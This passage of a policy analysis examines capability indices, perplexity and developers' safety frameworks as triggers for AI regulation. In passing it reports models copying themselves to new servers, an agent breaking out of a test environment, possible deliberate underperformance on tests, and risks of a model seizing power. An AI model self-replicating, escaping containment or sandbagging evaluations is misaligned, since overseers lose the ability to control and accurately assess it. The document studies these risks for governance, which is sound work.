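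At similar index values, however, Anthropic's models copied themselves or other models far more often than OpenAI's did. The rates were 16% against 0% near an index value of 150, and 81% against 33% near 155. Claudiness would predict this difference, because copying a model to a new server is an agent task. Abilities that the general index leaves out may matter a good deal for this risk. A threshold of 152 would probably also have missed the small open model Qwen3.6-27B, which succeeded as often as GPT-5.4. Epoch AI's September data has no value for it, but a related 35-billion-parameter model scored 145.

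A high index value does not guarantee competence at ordinary work either. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's staff. None met the standard the organisation expects of an employee, including the two at the top of the index. This matters for the argument about coups, which depends on AI being able to do people's jobs. If the index were the trigger for that risk, its cutoff would have to come from tests of whole jobs. Hong's result does not rule out today's models doing many of the jobs a government needs done, because those jobs are easier than the tasks at a research organisation.

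### A proposal to act at 205 points

The proposal by ptd is that AI developers commit to spending 25% of their computing on safety by the time a model reaches 205 points, with the share growing after that. The post presents the figure as an example of a specific, moderate commitment with a clear trigger, and admits that it rests on heavy simplification. Its reasoning runs as follows:

1. Nuclear plants often put 20–30% of their capital costs into safety, so 25% is a reasonable share for AI.
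2. The worst nuclear accident, Chernobyl, did about $700 billion of damage. The most damaging AI attack so far was arguably the 2026 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, at about $3–6 billion.
3. The strongest public model at the time of the theft was GPT-6 Astra, at 169 points.
4. Every five further points double the danger.

The midpoint of the Binance range is $4.5 billion, and $700 billion is about 156 times as much. That is 7.3 doublings, or 36 points, and adding 36 to 169 puts the line at 205.

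The conversion from index points to danger has the weakest support and the largest effect on the threshold. It relies on METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete about half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Epoch AI's current documentation confirms the link between points and time horizon only as a rough correspondence when the index was launched. Epoch AI has since changed its statistical method, and ptd also describes the link in the past tense. Even if the link still held, a model that can work on tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as dangerous. The same reasoning would put the threshold at 198 if danger doubled every four points, and at 213 if it doubled every six.

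The damage figures matter less, since doubling or halving either one moves the line by only five points. Taking $3 billion for Binance gives 208, and $6 billion gives 203. But the theft is a doubtful measure of what AI at 169 points can do. The argument contains no evidence that the thieves used Astra, and the theft took months of human preparation. The security executive Ori Segal argued in *The Jerusalem Post* in November 2026 that the only novelty was the hijacking of a Binance AI tool, and that the other steps needed no AI. If AI accounted for only a tenth of the damage, the line would move up by about 17 points.

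The nuclear comparison supports spending a quarter on safety well before the proposal would require it. Builders pay for a reactor's safety systems before it starts running, because an accident could happen at any time after that. Under the proposal, the duty would begin only when an AI model could do as much harm as the worst nuclear accident on record. A share of construction costs also doesn't translate easily into a share of computing, since nobody has settled which computing counts as safety work.

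The trigger would also leave developers little time to use their new safety budget. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that AI able to outdo the top human experts at nearly all intellectual work would arrive at about 210 points. At 14 points a year, the frontier would rise from 169 to 205, where the duty would begin, in about two and a half years, and reach 210 about four months later. The 210 figure is itself a forecast, and if danger doubled every six points, the duty would begin only after the milestone it is meant to precede. ptd concedes that the demand looks far too small beside stricter plans, but defends it as something companies might accept and later build on.

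One of those stricter plans uses no capability threshold. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies move most of their computing away from research on making models more capable, with independent auditors verifying how they use it. In their example, that research falls from 64% of a company's computing to about 19%. They estimate that capping that share at 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. Because the requirement starts on a set date, errors in measuring capability cannot delay it. But it applies even if models are not yet dangerous by then, which makes it harder to persuade companies that doubt the risk.

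No one can yet measure a score of 205 on the index. By Epoch AI's formula, a model at that level would score over 99% on WeirdML and almost 100% on ARC-AGI. To receive an index value, it would need to score below 90% on four benchmarks. Those benchmarks would need a difficulty of at least 178 if their slopes were like WeirdML's, and at least 195 if they were like ARC-AGI's. The meaning of 205 will therefore depend on benchmarks that do not yet exist, including whether they cover mathematics, office work or hacking. A government that adopted 205 as a threshold now would leave that choice to whoever builds the tests.

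A lower threshold would be easier to support, because evaluators could run replication tests or Karnofsky's limit evals on models across the index and see at what score they begin to succeed. Results for the seven models in the table suggest that models began to succeed at one simple kind of self-copying between 150 and 155, a range that frontier models had passed by early 2026.

### Incentives, and an index inside a company

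Epoch AI gets its results from its own tests, independent leaderboards and developers' reports. Developers usually pick results that flatter their models, so Epoch AI also includes results that it or others publish regardless of outcome. A company whose model is near a legal threshold could instead report only benchmarks in the model's weakest area. The formula adjusts for benchmark difficulty, but a benchmark that is hard for one model and easy for its rivals would still lower that model's index value. Astra's value would be six points lower based on its software results alone than on its mathematics results alone, a gap of about five months of progress at the current rate. A company could also publish too few results for its model to receive an index value. A regulator could reduce both problems by choosing the benchmarks and running them itself, but the index would then lose much of its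 advantage over a fixed set of tests.

Anthropic used a version of the index to track the pace of progress when it evaluated Claude Mythos Preview under its safety policy, according to the online notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. A companion page, *Epoch AI*, explains that Anthropic copied Epoch AI's code and added its own tests. Its version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results connect the internal data with the public data, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. A law that set its threshold at 205 points would have to specify which version of the index it meant, and outsiders could not recalculate a score that depends on a company's private tests.

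A trigger could also take effect when the index starts to rise faster, instead of when it reaches a set value. Epoch AI considers changes in the slope meaningful, though not its absolute value, and the leading score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 before. Such a rule would suit the worry that AI is beginning to speed up its own development, and no one would have to decide how many points are dangerous. However, it would be slow to detect a change. On the trend to June 2026, a leading model released on 3 September should have scored about 165, with a 90% range from 162 to 171. Astra's score of 169 was within that range, so that release alone could not show that progress had sped up. Epoch AI adds that its test for acceleration assumes the pace changes at a single moment, whereas a real acceleration might be gradual.

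## OpenAI's proposed limits on overall intelligence, and perplexity as a measure

OpenAI has proposed a trigger based on general ability that needs no benchmarks. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, asked AI developers to agree on limits to how intelligent AI becomes compared with people. Developers could pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards were good enough. Altman and Brockman favour perplexity as the gauge of progress, which measures how well a model predicts text.

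### A limit without a number

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman argue that keeping people in control is a reason both to continue building AI and to limit how far it surpasses them. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. The proposal applies the if-then commitments of existing safety policies to general ability instead of biology or hacking.

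OpenAI wants all leading developers to accept the limits so that careful ones do not fall behind. OpenAI says its own competitive position suffered in September, when it halted work on its strongest models because an agent had broken out of a test environment.

The essay gives no figure for the first limit. It names nobody to check compliance, sets no penalty and proposes no law. Altman has said that discussing perplexity could further the White House accord under which AI companies agreed to set safety standards, but that accord is also voluntary.

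Downes (2026), in a commentary also called *People must remain in control of the future*, considers the essay a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. This is fair as things stand, because a developer could endorse both principles today and change nothing. Limits that can rise would restrain a developer only if someone else decided whether its safeguards were good enough. The idea of a cap does have support outside OpenAI. Newton (2026), in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?*, described an emerging push for one at an October conference of AI executives, officials and non-profit leaders.

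### How perplexity works

A language model reads text one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. If the token that actually comes next had probability p, its "surprise" is −ln p, which is zero when p is 1 and grows as p falls. Log-perplexity is the average surprise over a text of N tokens:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Suppose a model gave the four tokens in a short line of code probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.6. Their surprises are 0.11, 0.69, 1.61 and 0.51, and the average of these, 0.73, is the log-perplexity. Perplexity is e^0.73, or about 2.1, so the model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing between two equally likely options for each token. A better model that gave the third token a probability of 0.4 would have a lower log-perplexity, 0.56.

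The notes *Perplexity of a probability distribution* express perplexity as a geometric mean of the inverse probabilities. Perplexity is therefore an unusual composite score, because the choice of text determines both the domains and their weights. For example, predicting the next line of a proof takes some mathematics, and predicting a bug fix takes some programming.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made the case for the measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), published eight days before the essay. He argues that a model gets most of its intelligence from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict a huge body of text, and that later methods mostly harness that intelligence. The scores therefore describe the "base model" that exists at the end of pretraining.

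### What OpenAI measured

According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR (Cotra and Denain, 2026), OpenAI published scores for 13 models released since 2022, all tested on the same unseen material from its own codebase. The levels below come from *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026). The middle column converts each level into the geometric mean probability the model gave to the correct tokens, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

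| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What Pachocki associates with the level |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4: effective step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Transformative ability in cybersecurity and advanced mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to mathematical problems that had long been open |
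| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50–51% | New abilities that nobody yet has tests for |

The last row is a forecast, while the other rows match abilities to scores after the fact. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, remarked that nobody had predicted which ability would appear at which level. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects this and other reactions.

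Cotra and Denain found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 takes less than five months at the newer rate, but would have taken nearly three years at the older one.

Benchmark-based indices such as Epoch AI's show no such break. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes on AI progress, suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits that its test set is small. Mowshowitz thinks an artefact is unlikely. METR offers another hypothesis, reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, which would affect benchmark results but not perplexity. While the question remains open, a perplexity limit and an index limit that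 looked equally distant in January could be reached many months apart.

### Different test sets

Pachocki concedes four weaknesses in the measure. One is that developers test on different text, so nobody can compare their published scores. They also divide text into tokens differently, which changes the average. For example, if two models have the same total surprise of 200 on a 1,000-character passage, but one splits it into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their log-perplexities are 0.8 and 1.0, although both average 0.2 per character. Mowshowitz notes that even OpenAI's series may have this problem, because the company changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

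These problems prevent a comparison of today's published figures, but a regulator could avoid most of them by choosing its own test text, keeping it secret and averaging over characters rather than tokens. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, did something similar for 19 open reasoning models, using text more recent than any model's training data and a measure that does not depend on the tokenizer. Scores on web pages, code and a miscellaneous mixture rose and fell together. This partly answers Ord's further complaint that OpenAI tested on code while newer models train on more of it.

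A model's perplexity also partly reflects how closely its training data resembles the test text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on different collections of text and compared them on benchmarks rather than by log-perplexity (their loss) on one fixed set of text. A legal threshold could still compare each developer's new model with its previous one, which needs no common scale across companies.

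Any of these uses needs a large test set. If the surprise per token has a standard deviation of 2, then 10,000 independent tokens give a standard error of 0.02, about as large as a year's progress before 2026. A million tokens reduce it to 0.002. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, so a real test would need more, but running a model once over a few million tokens takes little compute.

### No link to particular tasks

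A log-perplexity of 0.76 does not correspond to anything a model can do at work. This hardly matters for comparing companies, which can be ranked without reference to tasks, but it is a serious weakness in a legal trigger because a regulator has to explain what harm could occur beyond the threshold. O'Shei (2026) argues in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* that perplexity shows how well a model compresses text but gives no indication of how an agent would behave with access to real accounts. O'Shei would rather test whether models complete tasks, respect limits on their access and behave safely in isolated environments.

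That is a good argument against attaching safeguards to a perplexity score alone, but a weaker one against using the score to decide which models must take O'Shei's tests. Training compute has no link to tasks either, and the EU relies on it for this purpose.

Perplexity would do that job better than compute in one respect. More efficient training can keep a strong model below a compute threshold, such as California's 10^26 FLOP or the 10^25 in Anthropic's federal proposal, but a perplexity test would still detect it. Perplexity can also be measured before training finishes. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's reply to Pachocki, Kaplan (2026) agrees that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining.

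### Gains from reasoning

Perplexity doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining, which is its most serious weakness as a legal trigger. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. That 22-point gap represents more than a year and a half of progress on Epoch AI's index. Mowshowitz concludes from OpenAI's chart that nearly all of the improvement between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came from later training and the move to reasoning, because the two models have similar perplexity scores despite coming out almost three years apart. A limit at 0.80 would not have covered any of these models.

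Ivanov estimated how much AI progress happens without an improvement in perplexity. The index values of open models rose by 6.9 points a year at a fixed perplexity, compared with 13.3 points a year for the strongest open models. That puts the share at 52%, with a plausible range from 35% to 75%. If the same share held at the leading companies, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the result transfers directly to those companies. The slowdown could be smaller because companies under a cap would put more effort into improvements it doesn't restrict.

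Kaplan names this as a drawback, and Lorica summarises the worry that a cap on pretraining would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and that they could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train. The rule might then steer them towards the less safe method. Pachocki wants developers to combine perplexity with other measurements. If those included a benchmark index, and crossing either threshold were enough to trigger the duty, o3's benchmark results would have triggered it.

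### An unknown floor

No model can predict text perfectly, because people could always have written something else. Nobody knows the lowest possible perplexity for a given text. Pachocki expects small improvements to bring large gains in ability as models approach that limit.

If the floor for OpenAI's test set is 0.60, a fall from 0.76 to 0.68 removes half of the remaining avoidable surprise. If the floor is 0.40, the same fall removes less than a quarter. A single limit of 0.70 is still usable, since a model is either below it or not. A series of evenly spaced limits is harder to justify, because the later steps could be far more dangerous than the early ones. The steps would have to get smaller as scores fall, and the test set would have to grow to reduce measurement error accordingly. Comparisons between companies are also less reliable if each uses text with a different floor.

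### Making a model look worse

Under a perplexity limit, a developer close to the line would want its model to have higher perplexity. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. However capable it is, its perplexity is infinite, because any token containing Z has zero probability and therefore infinite surprise. A regulator could counter that trick by limiting how much any one token can add to the average surprise. Subtler versions would be harder to catch, because the obvious warning sign, a model performing far better than its perplexity suggests, also appears in any model with good reasoning training.

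A developer could also make the official score too high by measuring the base model early and calling the rest of the prediction training "fine-tuning". A rule could prevent this by counting the lowest score of any version of the model, much as SB 53 adds the compute from later training to the original total.

### Amodei's waiting period

On the same day as OpenAI's essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a "speed limit" on AI development. Under his plan, developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a "significantly more capable" model to help improve later ones. His main concern is recursive self-improvement. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and alignment. Landymore (2026) describes both decisions in *Sam Altman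 Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* and is sceptical of AI executives who warn about a pace they set themselves.

The two plans need different things from a measure. OpenAI's limit would hold until a developer had shown that its safeguards worked, so a limit in the wrong place could stop harmless work indefinitely or allow dangerous work to continue. Amodei's wait ends by itself. On an index that rises 14 points a year, researchers using models 60 to 90 days old would be about 2 to 3.5 points behind the newest. Triggering the wait by mistake therefore does little harm, which is a reason to set the trigger low.

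A "significantly more capable" standard still needs a measure of capability and a model to compare against. Perplexity would be a poor choice on its own, because by that measure o3 would not have counted as more capable than GPT-4o. A benchmark index would have shown that difference, but its error ranges are too wide for a regulator to detect a two-point gain reliably. If "significantly" meant five points, the leading model would qualify roughly every 130 days, and a new model would be waiting about half to two-thirds of the time.

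The choice of comparison model matters as much as the size of the step. If a wait were required only when a release was five points better than the one before, a developer could gain twenty points through small updates without ever waiting. Comparing each new model with the last one that completed a wait would prevent this.

General capability may also be the wrong thing to measure. The wait exists because a model might speed up AI research, so the most direct test is how much better it does research than its predecessor. A model could gain five index points by understanding video better without becoming more useful for building its successor, or become much more useful for that work with hardly any change in its index value. Lorica suggests tracking the share of model development work that AI does. That share measures the risk of self-improvement more directly than perplexity or a benchmark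 average, although developers would have to report it and outside auditors would have to be able to check it.

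## Developers' own frameworks: general capability as a signal to test further

Several AI developers already use general capability as a trigger in their safety frameworks, mostly to decide which models to test more closely. A high general score leads to some days or weeks of further testing. Tests in particular domains, such as biology and hacking, then determine which safeguards the model needs.

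### Microsoft's screen

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) is the clearest example. Microsoft uses benchmarks to screen its most advanced models for six general abilities that it considers precursors of dangerous ones:

- reasoning about everyday problems
- reasoning in science and mathematics
- reasoning over very long inputs
- understanding of physical space
- planning, using tools and working without supervision
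- difficult programming work

Microsoft then assesses "any model demonstrating frontier capabilities" more deeply in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; advanced autonomy; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Its testers try to bring out everything the model can do, for instance by fine-tuning it or giving it tools. They rate its risk in each domain as low, medium, high or critical, and a high or critical rating in any domain requires further review and safeguards before release.

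Microsoft screens every model covered by the frontier rules of laws such as the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. It also screens any model it fine-tunes with more than a third of the original model's training compute. If it doesn't know how much compute another company used to train the original, it sets the threshold at a third of 10^25 FLOP. In practice, Microsoft chooses which models to screen largely by compute, which of those to examine in depth by general benchmarks, and which safeguards to apply by domain tests. An efficient model below the legal compute thresholds could therefore go unscreened even if it would have scored highly on the general benchmarks.

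Microsoft runs the screen during pretraining, after pretraining, after later training and before release, and then at least every six months, since fine-tuning and new tools can make a released model more capable. It uses only benchmarks on which the best models typically score below 70%. GPQA-diamond, a science test, would no longer qualify because leading models scored about 90% on it in April 2026. Replacing easy benchmarks keeps the screen sensitive but means scores from different years are not comparable.

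Microsoft's description of the screen includes no cutoff score and no rule for combining the six results. This matters less than it would in a law, because a high score mainly leads to more testing. But outsiders can't check whether a model that didn't get the deeper assessment should have had one.

### Anthropic's fourfold rule

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) did put a number on the trigger. Version 2.2, from May 2025, required a full assessment of any model "notably more capable" than the last one to have had a full assessment. A model met this standard in either of two ways:

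- It performed better on automated tests in risky domains by an amount equal to at least a fourfold increase in "Effective Compute".
- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated since the last full assessment.

The company's Responsible Scaling Officer could also order an assessment. Otherwise, the model needed no further testing.

Effective Compute expresses a gain in performance as the amount of extra training compute that would have produced it. If a new model does as well as the old one would have done with four times the training compute, the increase is fourfold. Doubling both the compute and the efficiency of the algorithms would have that effect. The measure therefore includes gains from better algorithms, unlike a plain compute threshold. Anthropic planned to track it during pretraining, using a weighted mix of datasets such as coding and science, which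 makes it an averaging rule. Anthropic called the method an open research question.

The two conditions, a fourfold increase in effective compute and the passage of six months, cover different rates of progress. Anthropic's 2026 policy describes an illustrative year in which compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple, for a ninefold increase in effective compute. At that rate a fourfold increase takes about 7.6 months (ln 4 / ln 9 of a year), so the six-month condition applies first. If progress were twice as fast, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year and quadruple in about 3.8 months, before the six-month condition applied. If progress nearly stopped, the six-month condition would still require a full assessment twice a year.

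Because the comparison is with the last fully assessed model, small improvements also add up across releases. If each release is 1.5 times better than the one before, the fourth is 5.1 times better than the starting model and needs a full assessment.

In *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one critic objected that Anthropic promised only to check "routinely" whether a model met the conditions, and wanted a firm commitment to a full assessment at least every six months. Anthropic had reason to want a flexible schedule. Anthropic (2026) records in its log of policy changes that it once finished its evaluations three days after a three-month deadline, and that it later extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing. But without a fixed date for checking, a model could pass the fourfold mark some time before anyone noticed.

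Anthropic's policy required the company to treat a model as having crossed a danger threshold if the full assessment could not show that the model was far enough below it.

### What replaced the fourfold rule

Anthropic dropped the fourfold rule when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Under version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from July, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all its publicly available models, and any internal models whose risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those in earlier reports. Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis if it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those whose risks it has already analysed. The policy does not define this phrase with a number. Every released model now gets some regular scrutiny, however modest its abilities, but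 outsiders will find it harder to tell when a new model should trigger an extra analysis.

General capability also has a stronger role elsewhere in the new policy. Anthropic counts its threshold for automated AI research as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The threshold also counts as met if the company observes or expects "double the rate of progress" in aggregate AI capabilities, and automated research plausibly explains much of the increase. The baseline is the fastest progress sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to the research. According to its log, Anthropic clarified this wording in an April version because readers could have taken it to mean doubling researchers' productivity. That would be easier to reach, since twice the research effort does not necessarily produce twice the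 progress.

This composite threshold carries duties and applies to a whole company's pace of progress. On 10 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, basing this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that a day earlier, in the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had judged that the model itself did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible, but a rule based only on each model's own score would not have been triggered.

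A doubling in the pace of progress is difficult to measure. *Section 2*, a set of online notes on the system card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, reports that progress on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had sped up by between 1.86 and 4.3 times. The figure depends on when the analysis assumes the change began, and that assumption alone can put it above or below 2. In a passage quoted in the LessWrong post *Over eight months of progress in two analyzing the mythos*, Anthropic placed Mythos Preview 5.8 points above a trend that rose 13.6 points a year, which is about five months ahead of schedule. The later Claude Opus 4.7 was only 1.0 point above the trend, within the margin of error. A company could therefore reach opposite conclusions about its pace depending on which of these models it looked at.

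Anthropic has since gone further than its policy requires. On 30 November it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that it also plans to publish a framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027.

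### NAVER, Magic and NVIDIA

NAVER, a South Korean internet company, adopted a rule similar to Anthropic's in its 2024 AI Safety Framework. The company aimed to evaluate its most capable systems for loss of control every three months, or sooner if performance had increased sixfold. A model that scores 50% on a test can't score 300%, so a sixfold increase has to be measured on another scale, and NAVER suggested computing power as an indicator. The sixfold condition would seldom trigger an early evaluation, because performance growing at a steady pace would have to increase 1,296-fold a year (6^4) to meet it within three months. It is mainly a safeguard against a single very large jump.

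Magic, a startup that builds AI for programming, said in its 2024 AGI Readiness Policy that once a model exceeded 50% on LiveCodeBench, a public set of programming problems, it would put a full system of dangerous-capability tests in place before substantial further development or public release. A coding test is a reasonable signal for a company that makes only coding models, but a weak one for a developer whose models might improve faster in biology. The benchmark also adds new problems over time, so a score of 50% may represent different levels of ability in different editions.

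NVIDIA's 2025 risk assessment for frontier models rates a model on its capability, intended use and autonomy. The rating determines how much further assessment and oversight the model needs. Including use and autonomy brings the rating closer to actual risk, because a capable model that only summarises documents has fewer ways to do harm than one that controls a company's computers. The weakness is that a model's intended use can change while the model stays the same. NVIDIA publishes the weights of many of its models, and people who download them can use them for something else.

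### OpenAI's highest-category rule

Under the first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI rated a model as low, medium, high or critical in four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and autonomy. The model's overall rating was its highest rating in any category. In 2024, OpenAI rated GPT-4o medium overall because it rated the model medium for persuasion and low in the other three categories. OpenAI could release only models rated medium or below after safeguards, and could continue developing only those rated high or below.

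Averaging the ratings would have been dangerous. If low counts as 1 and critical as 4, a model rated low in three categories and critical in the fourth would average 1.75, below medium, and qualify for release. The highest-category rule also requires fewer assumptions, since people only have to agree that a high rating in one domain is about as serious as a high rating in another, whereas an average assumes that the steps between levels are equal.

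A model rated medium in all four categories got the same overall rating as one rated medium in persuasion and low in the other three, so the overall rating did not reflect any added danger from combining moderate abilities.

OpenAI replaced this version in 2025 and now uses the High and Critical levels described in the first section, with safeguards that depend on the domain. Reaching one of these levels in a single domain is still enough to require safeguards, as the company's slowdown over cybersecurity in August 2026 illustrated. Microsoft's second stage follows the same rule.

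### Models within a year of the best

Which models enter these processes often depends on terms such as "frontier". The Frontier Model Forum defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms all others that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months. The comparison can use ordinary benchmarks or tests of high-risk abilities. *Frontier AI Auditing* uses the term for models and whole AI systems that are "no more than a year behind the state-of-the-art" on a wide range of general benchmarks. Both definitions are relative, like the EU's comparison with the most advanced models, but they specify how far behind a model may be.

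The Epoch index gives a rough idea of where these lines would fall. As of early December 2026, the strongest model at least a year old appears to be Gemini 3 Pro, at 153, so both definitions would put the line at about that level. Claude Opus 4.6, at 155, would count as frontier, while GPT-5, at 150, would not. By late April 2027, GPT-5.5 Pro, at 162, will also be a year old, which will raise the line above Opus 4.6 even though that model's abilities will not have changed.

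The gap between the line and the best model depends on the pace of progress. At 14 index points a year, the line is about 14 points behind the best model. If progress sped up to 28 points a year, the gap would widen to 28 points within a year, and the definitions would probably cover many more models. If progress slowed to 6 points a year, the definitions would cover only models close to the best one. *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges this and recommends that any official threshold be open to change.

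If progress stopped for more than a year, the Frontier Model Forum's definition would cover at most one model, because a newer model that only matched the best old one would not qualify. The definition in *Frontier AI Auditing* would still cover every model that matched the best score. Both definitions would stop covering the models just behind the leader. A regulator could solve this by adding an absolute minimum and covering every model within a year of the frontier, plus any model above the level at which earlier ones began to fail safety tests.

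The two definitions would also respond differently to a pause in releases like Anthropic's. The Frontier Model Forum compares models only with widely deployed ones. If every company kept its best new models private, the line would stop rising within a year, and any stronger private model would remain above it. "State of the art" could include private models, in which case a public model could lose frontier status because of a system that nobody outside its developer had seen.

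Both definitions exclude narrow models. A model that only designs proteins is not general-purpose, however dangerous its designs might be. The Frontier Model Forum's wording allows a general-purpose model to qualify through tests of high-risk abilities, so it could cover a chatbot that is mediocre overall but exceptional at biology. *Frontier AI Auditing* uses only general benchmarks, so it would miss that chatbot unless a separate biology threshold covered it.

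### Which errors a two-stage design can correct

Developers commonly screen models before testing them in detail. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from April 2025, describes three kinds of assessment, in which developers compare a model with one they have already judged safe, test whether it has a skill whose lack now limits would-be attackers, or simulate much of an attack. A comparison takes days and is often enough for a weaker model. Testing for such a skill can take a couple of weeks, and simulations need even more resources. Developers typically skip the detailed tests for models they expect to remain well below the frontier on general benchmarks.

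The domain tests can clear a harmless model that does well on the screen, but a dangerous model that does badly never gets the tests that would have found the danger. The score that triggers domain tests should therefore be low, and the Frontier Model Forum agrees that developers may reasonably err on the side of testing too many models.

In an invented example, a company trains 40 models a year, four of them dangerous. Its screen sends 90% of the dangerous models and 30% of the harmless ones on to domain tests, which detect 90% of the dangerous models they examine. The company tests about 14 models a year and finds 3.2 of the four dangerous ones on average. If it lowers the screening threshold so that 99% of the dangerous models and 60% of the harmless ones go on to domain tests, it tests about 26 and finds 3.6. That is roughly 34 extra assessments for each additional dangerous model found,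 which is many if the danger is modest but few if the model could help cause a catastrophe.

This screen works only as well as general capability predicts dangerous capabilities. It might have exempted Qwen3.6-27B from detailed tests because the small open model was well behind the frontier, yet the model copied itself in a third of Air and colleagues' runs. The Frontier Model Forum recognises that models trained mainly on biological sequences may need testing at any size, as may weaker models with a new ability that helps with laboratory work. It also suggests investigating unexpectedly low scores, which could mean that the test went wrong or that the model underperformed on purpose.

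A sensitive screen is of limited use if the second-stage tests can't distinguish between the models it flags. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the work of entry-level researchers. Most of the company's autonomy tests had become too easy to be informative, so the conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

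Anthropic responded to this difficulty with another general trigger, a promise to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities. It published one for Opus 4.6 even though it had concluded that the model was below the research threshold. When domain tests no longer give a clear answer, a comparison of general ability can at least ensure that the developer writes down its argument for safety.

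### Dangers that have no test of their own

A broad screen can flag a model whose abilities could combine in an unexpected way, but the company usually follows up with a fixed list of domain tests. If none of them finds a dangerous capability, the company has no further step to take. The tests could miss the risk of a model seizing power, which no single domain test covers. The Frontier Model Forum mentions another risk, that an attacker could use one model to generate ideas and a second to carry them out, although neither would show the dangerous capability if tested alone.

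Lists of domains do change. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) had thresholds for three domains, and the 2026 version added loss of control and harmful manipulation. Microsoft looks for new risks through open-ended testing, conversations with outside experts and monitoring of incidents. This work can lead to a new domain, but a sharp rise in a general score does not by itself require anyone to look for one.

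Anthropic's 2025 policy came closer to such a requirement. A full assessment had to include a compelling case that none of the threats the company left unevaluated posed a substantial risk. This is hard to prove because people can only rule out dangers they have thought of. In the misalignment chapter of its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic also claims that its "threat modeling is sufficient", but that claim covers only one kind of danger. A company could support the broader claim by giving outside experts time with each new model and asking them to find a route to serious harm that existing tests do not cover.

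Anthropic's threshold for doubled progress is another way to address risks that have no test, because it uses a general measure to trigger safeguards. Its recommendations for the whole industry at that point include preventing insiders, including the chief executive, from using AI to cause a catastrophe. This is one of the few safeguards in any framework that would hinder a takeover by a company's own leaders. Anthropic does not promise to follow the industry recommendations unilaterally. Its own plan is narrower and includes logging all critical AI development work and using AI to search the logs for worrying behaviour by people or models.

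As domain tests improve, Microsoft, by contrast, plans to replace the general benchmarks in its screen with more direct tests for the five dangers on its list. This should catch more models that are weak overall but good at hacking or biology. It would also remove the part of the process most likely to flag a model that is getting better at everything else. Microsoft could avoid this by keeping the general benchmarks alongside the domain tests and examining a model more closely if it scores high on either.

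## Definitions of human-level AI used as cutoffs

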